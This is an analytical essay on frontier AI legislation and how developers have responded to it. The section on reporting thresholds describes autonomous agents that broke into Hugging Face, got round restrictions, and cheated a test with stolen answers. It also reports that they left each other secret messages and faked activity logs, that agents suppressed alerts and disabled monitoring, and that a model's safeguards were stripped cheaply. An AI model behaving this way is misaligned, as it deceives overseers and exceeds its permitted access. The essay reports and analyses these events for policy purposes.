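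A statute can also authorize an order to stop. If Europe brings in a fifth of the developer's revenue, a four-week withdrawal from the European market would cost it about $770 million in sales, on top of any fine. SB 53 lets courts issue injunctions to protect whistleblowers but has no similar clause for halting a dangerous release.

Liability could be larger still. SB 53 leaves other remedies intact, so people harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law. They could use the company's framework as evidence that it knew of a danger and had described a precaution. Under SB 813, an audit that meets an identified standard is also relevant in such a case but does not settle it. However, a company cannot pay more than it has, so beyond some point liability for a larger harm no longer adds to its caution. A catastrophe that costs $500 billion would bankrupt it, and so would one that costs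 $2 trillion.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using liability as an incentive in the other direction. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies that certify developers. A developer could choose whether to join, and one that met a body's heightened standard of care would receive protection from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. (A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim damages.)

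Ball doubts that a central government agency could adapt quickly enough to this technology. He wants several competing bodies to try different technical standards and methods of checking. He compares the scheme to a constitution because it sets up a process for solving problems without fixing the solutions in advance. In this respect it closely resembles reflexive law and meta-regulation.

The reward could motivate developers far more than a state fine. If a developer expects a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion judgment over misuse, protection from it is worth about $100 million a year. But that protection also removes an equal financial incentive to prevent misuse, which the private body's standard has to replace. If the standard is weak, the developer has less reason to take care than before. Competition between private bodies adds to this danger, because developers may prefer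 the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government could refuse to authorise a lenient body, but its officials would again need the expertise to recognise a weak standard.

SB 813 adopted part of this idea. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the bill. The enacted law includes designated private bodies and what the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls a "voluntary flexible framework". It does not include protection from lawsuits, so developers have less reason to volunteer, although a favourable audit may still impress a jury or an insurer.

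### Turning a danger into a legal category

Before any of these duties can apply, legislators have to define a technical danger in terms a court can use, and the easiest is a number. Engineers estimate the computation for training a large language model at about six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or part of a word in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York, but nine times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the state laws apply too.

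Ball objects that a numerical threshold becomes outdated. Many early thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run. SB 53 addresses this by counting later training. He adds that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as the frontier advances, and eventually reaches small firms that cannot cope with the duties. He would rather regulate the whole company, including all its models and internal practices. California's revenue test is a step in this direction. A state department must also recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

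The category of *catastrophic risk* is harder to apply than a numerical threshold. The risk must be foreseeable and involve a single incident that would cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

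These conditions exclude many serious harms. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a hundred hospitals, a human has supervised the attack, so it appears to fall outside the definition. A million small frauds that cost $5 billion altogether would not count either, unless they form a single incident. Legislators had reasons to define the category narrowly, since a developer can prepare better for a short list of dangers than for everything that might go wrong, but a developer can also comply fully while ignoring the risks that are not on the list.

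The EU chose a much more open category. Its *systemic risk* is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Samuel Carey argues that this category makes uncertainty permanent. The definition gives him some support because it always applies to the most advanced models. By the time researchers understand what one generation can do, the most advanced models are newer ones that they understand less well.

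Permanent uncertainty is uncomfortable for a company that wants to know when it has done enough, though legislators may prefer it to a list that is certain but out of date. The code of practice reduces the discomfort by naming four risks that its signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list includes cyberattacks supervised by humans, so signatories would have to consider the attack on the hospitals.

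Luhmann called a possible harm a *risk* if people attribute it to a decision, and a *danger* if they attribute it to something outside their control. For a patient in one of those hospitals, the attack is a danger. By defining catastrophic or systemic risks and requiring developers to assess them, legislators treat the same harm as a risk that comes from the company's decision to build or release the model. The definition doesn't make the patient safer, but it allows a court to examine the company's decisions.

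### Does the law have any grip on AI?

Some scholars doubt that courts can do even this. Scott Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal. Veitch calls this *a-legality*, the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's term for behaviour that a legal order cannot classify as either. He considers it a category mistake to apply legal norms to an AI agent's decisions, because the agent is not a legal person and the threat of punishment does not motivate it.

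Veitch contrasts this with the companies that build the models. They say that copying text and images from the internet to train a model is lawful, and copyright holders disagree, but both sides agree that the question has a legal answer. Veitch expects this stage to pass. In his account, companies first develop the technology within the law or in its loopholes, and then the law can no longer control the systems they created.

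The statutes on frontier AI avoid the supposed category mistake because they impose duties on companies rather than models. California can fine a developer for failing to report what its model did. SB 53 also describes a model's conduct without treating the model as a person. One part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The law has long dealt with dogs in a similar way, since an owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog cannot commit a crime.

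Veitch makes other arguments that this reply does not answer. Large companies can move across borders more easily than the authorities that pursue them, and governments that buy AI systems may be reluctant to expose how those systems work. These are serious obstacles to punishing illegal conduct, but they do not show that the conduct is neither legal nor illegal.

His argument is strongest where no company still controls the system. He gives the example of agents that manage their own money and computing power and run on blockchains, which are networks of computers without a central operator. Published or stolen model weights raise a similar problem. Ball notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that users can frequently remove the safeguards with very little computing power. California can still penalise such a developer for a false risk assessment,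 and the European Commission can tell it to withdraw the model, but neither measure deletes the copies on other people's machines.

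## What have AI developers done under these statutes so far?

Most of the record comes from California, because its SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026 and the European Commission could not impose fines until August. Illinois's record will start particularly late, because large developers there do not need a safety framework until January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

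Even in California, it is hard to tell which of the companies' actions the law caused, because SB 53 began to apply to all the leading American developers on the same day, leaving no similar group for comparison. The next best evidence is what the companies were already doing before 2026 and what they did when a promise became hard to keep.

### Frameworks older than the law

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Nobody could enforce these promises, but the second went further than SB 53, which sets no minimum for what developers must commit to in their frameworks.

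A developer that had already published a framework covering the required topics could comply with much of SB 53 by leaving it on its website, so the presence of a framework there in 2026 is weak evidence that the law influenced the developer.

In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI designed it expressly to align with the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. This is good evidence that legislation influenced a developer, because no company would design a document around three states' requirements unless those requirements existed or were on their way. Two of the laws were not yet in force, so OpenAI acted before it could be penalized under them. But the employers in Edelman's research were also quick to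 adopt structures that would look right in court, and the framework doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers now test models differently.

SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, a duty with no obvious voluntary forerunner. Developers are unlikely to have done this without a law, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many arrive or how informative they are. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This secrecy makes the law's effect hard to evaluate, because the summaries are the conduct it most probably created and much of what the public can see developers doing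 began before it.

### One promise, two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, OpenAI described it as the first launch it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but classified it this way as a precaution. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the classification brings extra safeguards, some of which are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

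The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without these safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI said the group had misinterpreted the framework. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had released with the model, where it had explained that the extra safeguards apply only under narrower conditions.

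OpenAI had written the promise, and it published its own interpretation of it along with the model. If the developer's interpretation is final, it can escape almost any duty by publishing a clarification. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a framework the same way, although a framework is not a contract. In OpenAI's favor, it had classified the model as High without being sure that it had to. If this caution had exposed the company to a penalty, it would have had a reason to wait for proof next time.

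The dispute also depends on whether OpenAI changed its framework or only explained what it already meant, because the duty to publish and justify changes does not cover explanations.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by The Midas Project in July, claims to have found a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. It adds that companies write the standards they are held to and also judge whether they have met them, which is plainly true under SB 53. The claim about commitments giving way is harder to assess, because a group that tracks changes to safety policies and breaches of them will collect more broken promises than kept ones. Testing it would require a list of every occasion on which a promise conflicted with a release, and a count of how often the company kept the promise. Short and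 Toffel could do something similar for American factories because regulators had inspection records, but nobody inspects AI developers in this way.

### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Also in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

The law could not hold Anthropic to the pledge, because a developer has to comply only with its current framework and has 30 days to explain a change. Suppose a company has promised to pause training if a model passes a certain test of dangerous abilities, and its newest model passes. The company breaks the law if it keeps training with the promise still in place, but if it removes the promise first, it seems to owe the public only an explanation within 30 days.

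The duty may even discourage strict promises. Before 2026, a company that broke one risked embarrassment, but now it also risks a lawsuit from the attorney general. A company that never promised much faces little risk. Coglianese and Lazer described the same reasoning in a firm that would rather not plan if the regulator could make it carry out its plans. A lawyer who reviewed a framework in January 2026 might well have advised the company to delete any pledge it was not sure it could keep.

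This may have happened at Anthropic, but that is a guess. Competition could also explain the rewrite, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that don't, with or without SB 53. The timing fits both explanations. One way to test them would be to check whether developers not covered by the statute loosened their promises in the same months.

SB 53 may still have been useful here. When a company has to publish its reasons for a change, employees, customers and legislators have something specific to dispute. But Anthropic had been publishing its policy voluntarily for more than two years, so it might have explained the change anyway.

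### Below the reporting threshold

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had carried out the break-in during an internal test. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

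SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had been less certain in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody had been hurt. An incident of the fourth kind must meet all three of its conditions.

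| Condition | Reason to think the incident met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They may just have used every available means to solve the task |
| This happens outside a test designed to provoke it | OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company | It happened during a test |
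| It shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a complicated attack without human instructions | Financial damage was limited, and most improvements in capability raise the possible consequences somewhat |

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, so the answer would have been just as uncertain under their laws.

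In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception considerably easier to establish, but they help less in deciding whether the incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe. A developer has only 15 days after discovering an incident to decide whether it must report, and may know less by then than METR did in August. Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 gets the order wrong, because officials need reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the developer has to report only if it was both.

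A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is partly right, since a small office that received a report about every stolen password would learn very little. But a developer needs to supply little more than the date and a short summary, so legislators could require reports for many more events without burdening anyone much.

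The public learned of the incident sooner than SB 53 would have required. Even if the 15 days had started with Hugging Face's announcement, the deadline would have been 31 July, and OpenAI published its account on 21 July. However, the victim had already noticed the attack and gone public. Another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, remained undisclosed until Reuters reported it months later. Publicity can replace a legal duty when the victim notices an incident and is willing to talk about it, so a reporting duty matters most when only the developer's employees know.

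Nobody outside the state government can yet count the reports that developers filed in 2026, and the first official summary is due in 2027. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even a published count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could result from few incidents or from developers reading the definition narrowly.

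### What followed voluntarily

After the July incident, OpenAI disclosed far more than the date and short summary that a report to the state would have contained. It published a technical account and allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but it limited what they examined. The investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. As a result, outsiders learned much more about the agents' behaviour than about the managers' decisions.

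OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it then asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It defines such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

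OpenAI's proposed definition fits the July incident well but might miss others. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The definition does not seem to cover such a case, because no outside organisation is involved. A separate part of OpenAI's proposal, for stronger protection against models that get round a developer's internal controls, would at least address the problem.

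A company may ask for regulation because it thinks the rule is right, but it may also have other reasons. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI had just faced heavy scrutiny, and a legal duty would apply to its competitors too. It may also have expected legislators to act anyway, and thought it better to propose a definition than to wait for one.

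OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. SB 53 did not require this, since it gives the state no power to stop training. The first pause also came before the attorney general's subpoena. But the statute may have contributed indirectly. In July Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before the company continues developing a model with "critical" cyber capabilities. He and the founder of the Midas Project both thought the model involved in the July incident very much appeared to have reached that level. Because SB 53 had made following the framework a legal duty, OpenAI's managers had a legal as well as a practical reason to pause if they came to share Calvin's view.

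The pauses would look the same from outside whether managers feared another accident, losing customers, or being sued. Separating these motives would require reading what managers and lawyers wrote to one another at the time. A few companies could also share a motive but feel it more or less strongly, and we can't measure that strength from a single company's decision to pause.

Several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. No statute required them to sign, but law may still have influenced them, since companies sometimes accept voluntary rules in the hope of avoiding compulsory ones. If that was a motive here, the companies were responding to statutes that did not yet exist, and comparing their conduct with the duties already in force would not reveal this.

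### California sues under older laws

State officials also responded to the July incident. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his view that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety.

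California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the testing environment and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the article appeared.

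OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He listed the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents, so his complaint about being singled out has some merit, but these disclosures do not address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

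The duty to follow a framework was meant to deal with companies that break their own safety policies, but Bonta's two claims rest on older, more general laws. The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second relies on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 could in principle support the first claim.

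The penalties per violation are much smaller than under SB 53. Bonta asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and he names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted every loss of control as one violation by each entity, the penalties for 80 cases would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, the total for a million customers would be $5 billion.

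The other remedies Bonta seeks probably matter more. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. California's nineteenth-century nuisance law could give a court more say over how a developer tests its models than SB 53, which legislators wrote for frontier AI.

This power makes the law less predictable. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and the judge would have to weigh the two without any legal standard for a secure test. Luhmann thought that judgments of this kind strain the law. Other developers might learn from the decision what one court found unreasonable at OpenAI in 2026, but they would have to work out what it implies for a different model two years later.

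The case also shows how hard it is to get information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. Either way, an investigator needs to know which logs to ask for. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

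Some Californians think a stricter law would have prevented the incident or at least exposed it earlier. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, and nobody can test the claim. Still, audits might have let outsiders examine OpenAI's testing environment before July. Newsom's office replied that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved.

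Two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for further legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If the legislature adopts such standards, a court will be able to judge a developer's tests against them, not only against the developer's own promises.

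## Can a statute control its own side effects?

The stricter standards that California is considering would give courts more basis for their rulings, but they would also require more of developers than SB 53 does, and any duty that changes conduct can have unwelcome effects. Critics predicted such side effects long before the current statutes took effect. Evidence from other fields supports some of these predictions, while others rest only on plausible reasoning about incentives.

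### Staying below the line

A developer can escape a statute that applies above 10²⁶ training operations by stopping training just short of that number, but nobody has yet shown that one has. Economists who suspect this kind of avoidance look for *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just below a threshold, as when many firms report 49 employees because new duties begin at 50. Bunching would be hard to spot among frontier developers because there are so few of them and they publish little about how they train their models. Deliberate avoidance also seems unattractive under SB 53, because the company would give up some of its model's ability, in a market where customers can easily switch to a better one, just to avoid preparing a few documents.

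Models can also fall outside a statute's scope without developers trying to avoid it. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that analysts at the Center for a New American Security expected the price of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A developer could then have used three times the threshold amount and still spent less than $100 million. SB 53 has no cost condition, but a fixed number of operations can also miss capable models. By one estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 3 per cent of 10²⁶ operations to train, yet it outscored frontier models only a few months older on one benchmark.

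Supporters can reply that the threshold only determines which companies officials should look at, and that any test that is easy to apply will misclassify some of them. A test of dangerous abilities would be more relevant, but a company learns the result only after training the model, and can train it to do badly on the test.

The thresholds inside a developer's own framework are easier to manipulate, because a company can avoid the safeguards it promised for "High capability" models by classifying a model below that level. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may have made the lower classification look legally safer. Having an outside evaluator classify models would remove much of this incentive.

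### Fixed costs and departures

A compliance cost of $3 million a year would be 0.006 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 0.5 per cent for one with $600 million. Large firms may welcome such a cost. In Lindsey's account of the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, America's biggest meatpackers first opposed federal inspection, then supported it once Congress had agreed that taxpayers would pay the inspectors. Smaller packers still had to meet the standards. Lindsey relies partly on the historian Gabriel Kolko, and other historians dispute Kolko's view that such laws mainly served big business.

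A clearer recent case is Mississippi's requirement that social media platforms verify their users' ages. Dickinson (2026) reports in *Law Proofing the Future* that the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state and that Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

In frontier AI, unlike in social media, the price of computing keeps out far more competitors than SB 53 does, because a firm that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can also pay someone to write a framework. The law's revenue threshold also exempts smaller developers from the most expensive duties. The EU has gone further. Its 2026 amendments extended simpler documentation and lower fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Exemptions are risky, however, because a small company can also build a dangerous model.

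Critics of SB 1047 also predicted that developers would release models later or move their work abroad. The study of Google's Play Store after the GDPR suggests that developers do sometimes leave, although its estimate may be too high. But when a law applies to companies that sell in the state, a developer can't escape it by moving its laboratory unless it also gives up its Californian customers. SB 53 doesn't require approval before a release, so any direct delay is roughly the time it takes to write the transparency report.

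Because the public report is due only when a developer releases a model, a company with awkward test results has a reason to hold back the release and keep using the model internally. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use partly address this, but if a company did this, customers would still get the model later and the public would learn less about it.

### More paper, more states

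SB 53 normally requires quarterly risk summaries even if nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may file reports that meet the requirement without improving anyone's understanding. Outsiders cannot check this 2025 prediction because the summaries are confidential.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, cite American environmental law as a precedent. It requires impact statements for many projects, at perhaps $250,000 to $2 million each, yet the Government Accountability Office found little information on what the analyses cost or achieve. That is a serious criticism, although a lack of evidence about benefits does not show that there are none. Dickinson and Frazier think that disclosure without officials who can evaluate it creates only the appearance of oversight.

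Even a dull report is useful because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that writes "no material change" four times a year has made four statements that may later turn out to be false. Asking for details, such as how many people tested the model and for how long, would make it harder to copy last quarter's text, but it would also encourage companies to do whatever improves those numbers.

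Companies face more paperwork when states define the companies and models they cover differently. When California's SB 53 passed, New York's bill also used training costs to decide which models it covered. A Michigan bill would have covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A company with twenty models at $6 million each would have been a frontier developer in Michigan, though none of its models would have come near California's threshold.

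New York has since brought its definitions close to California's, so on this point the critics' warning may have helped prevent the outcome they predicted. Where differences remain, as with reporting deadlines, a developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere.

Uniform rules have a side effect too, because any mistake in them spreads. California's flammability rule for furniture became a national standard in practice, and manufacturers everywhere met it by using flame retardants that may be toxic. Similarly, if California's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow, so are the definitions that New York and Illinois copied from it.

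### An agency with little to do

Dean Ball, whose idea of private certification partly survives in SB 813, worried about what a regulator would do once it existed. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagined an employee of the Frontier Model Division, an agency that an earlier version of SB 1047 would have created.

The division's formal job was to receive safety certifications from developers and file them. If AI disasters became common, the FBI and other agencies would step in. If they stayed rare, the employee would have almost nothing to do, and an idle agency has trouble defending its budget. Suppose that many parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions are powerful in California, and legislators turn to the officials who know most about frontier models. The division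 has no authority over education, but it has many certifications on file and can always find one that looks doubtful. It writes a stern letter or demands records, and perhaps the attorney general sues. At the next session, grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers.

Ball also found a clause that would have made this easier. In the version he read, the division could lower the threshold for *fine-tuned* models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The division could then have extended the rules to almost any model made for schools or law firms without asking the legislature.

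Legislators dropped the division from the bill before Newsom vetoed it, so the story remains a thought experiment. It depends on the agency being idle and having no other mission. California assigned the job of receiving reports under SB 53 to an office that also handles fires and earthquakes, so that office has no need to look for more work. New York's new office is a better test, since its subject is frontier AI and developers pay for it. Ball will have been largely right if that office is investigating classroom software in five years without the legislature having told it to.

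One reader of the essay replied that a minimal law may be the best protection against a worse one. The reader argued that without an agency, politicians would respond to the first scandal with a new statute, written in a panic and broader than SB 1047. This is also a prediction. OpenAI and others proposed changes to SB 53 after the Hugging Face incident, which fits the reader's view, but no one knows what they would have proposed if SB 53 had not existed.

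### What legislators cannot know

These warnings are examples of a more general problem that scholars now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply but don't yet know which of its effects will matter. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission of the 1900s thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

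AI may be a particularly hard case. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat it as a complex system, one whose parts interact so much that an observer cannot predict how the whole will behave from knowledge of the parts. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's error in training will fall as they add computing power, but not which practical abilities it will gain. Once companies connect models to one another and to power or water networks, a small fault can spread a long way. Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk through effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", because complex systems tend to fail in unforeseen ways.

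The same reasoning applies to the side effects of statutes. Merton listed ignorance first among the reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. The legislators who removed the criminal record box from job applications presumably did not expect employers to use race to guess who had a record.

Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology alone. In his history, people first marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, hailed printing as a "divine art" before it worried about what people would print. He adds that legislators lack the scattered, local knowledge that good rules would need, and that large companies have the strongest reasons to influence those rules. Agencies also find outdated rules hard to change, he says. He prefers the *common law*, the general principles that judges develop case by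 case in areas such as negligence, contract and defamation. If a chatbot spreads a damaging falsehood, a court can consider whether the company was at fault even if no statute covers chatbots. With Frazier, he argues that lawsuits reveal facts that no legislature could have anticipated.

California's suit against OpenAI gives an idea of how this would work, because it relies mostly on old and general law. The suit has already made new information about OpenAI's testing public, but it also leaves a judge, who has no more foresight than a legislator, to decide what secure testing means. Dickinson and Frazier accept that truly new, systemic risks may call for targeted statutes, as long as the statutes are temporary.

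The argument from ignorance is also stronger against some statutes than others. Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* uses it against proposals to favour the kinds of AI that create jobs. Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, and officials who want to pick job-creating AI would have to predict a technology's uses better than he did. Requiring companies to publish their test results takes much less foresight and may even reduce the ignorance.

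### Waiting has effects too

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same ignorance but reach the opposite conclusion. They describe an MIT experiment with a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus. After the researchers spent about $200 removing its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues concede that getting instructions is not the hardest part of a biological attack. But others with a copy of the model could also remove its safeguards, and a statute passed the following year would not reach every copy.

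They think the costs and benefits of AI are both uncertain, and that this uncertainty favours precaution. They would regulate the technology itself, including its development, as well as particular uses. A legislature that waits also allows changes that nobody controls.

Kolt and colleagues explain when precaution makes economic sense. The cost of acting early usually grows linearly, while the cost of delay can grow exponentially. Suppose a newly found fault may affect 100 companies' systems, and a $5 million safeguard would stop it now. If the fault is real, each affected system will cost $10,000 to repair. If the number of affected systems doubles every week, there will be 102,400 after ten weeks, and repairs will cost about $1 billion. The safeguard is then worthwhile even if there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that the fault is real. If instead 100 more systems are affected each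 week, repairs will cost $11 million after ten weeks, and the safeguard is worthwhile only if that chance is above 45 per cent.

Dickinson could answer that the harms of regulation multiply too. One invention leads to others, so a rule that blocks the first also blocks the later ones, and nobody will know what they would have been. Each side can claim that the other's mistake grows with time, and we cannot tell from general theory which grows faster, because that depends on the duty the statute imposes. A rule that halts a line of research might block later inventions, but a requirement to publish a transparency report hardly could.

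Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can reverse if they turn out to be wrong. This counts against publishing the weights of a potentially dangerous model, since nobody can collect the copies. The implication for statutes is less clear, because a legislature can always repeal them in theory but often leaves them in force for decades.

### Steamboats, medicines and red flags

Lindsey compares SB 1047 with several old laws that took a long time to correct. Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, the year the *Moselle*'s boilers exploded at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. Judges appointed inspectors, who had to understand steamboats but have no financial interest in building them, and few such people existed. The 1838 Act required "suitable" lifeboats but didn't say how many. When the *Henry Clay* was wrecked near New York in 1852, it was carrying about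 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died.

Congress passed a second Act 33 days later, with detailed rules on boilers and licences for pilots. Local officials still applied them unevenly. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. A third Act, in 1871, created a national inspection service and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. About 1,000 people still died on the *General Slocum* in 1904, weeks after federal inspectors had passed the ship with rotten life jackets on board, so Lindsey is too generous in thinking no massive reform was needed after the 1871 Act.

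The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was also too weak. It required honest labels, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the act did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure. Until 1938, manufacturers could sell a new drug without first showing that it was safe.

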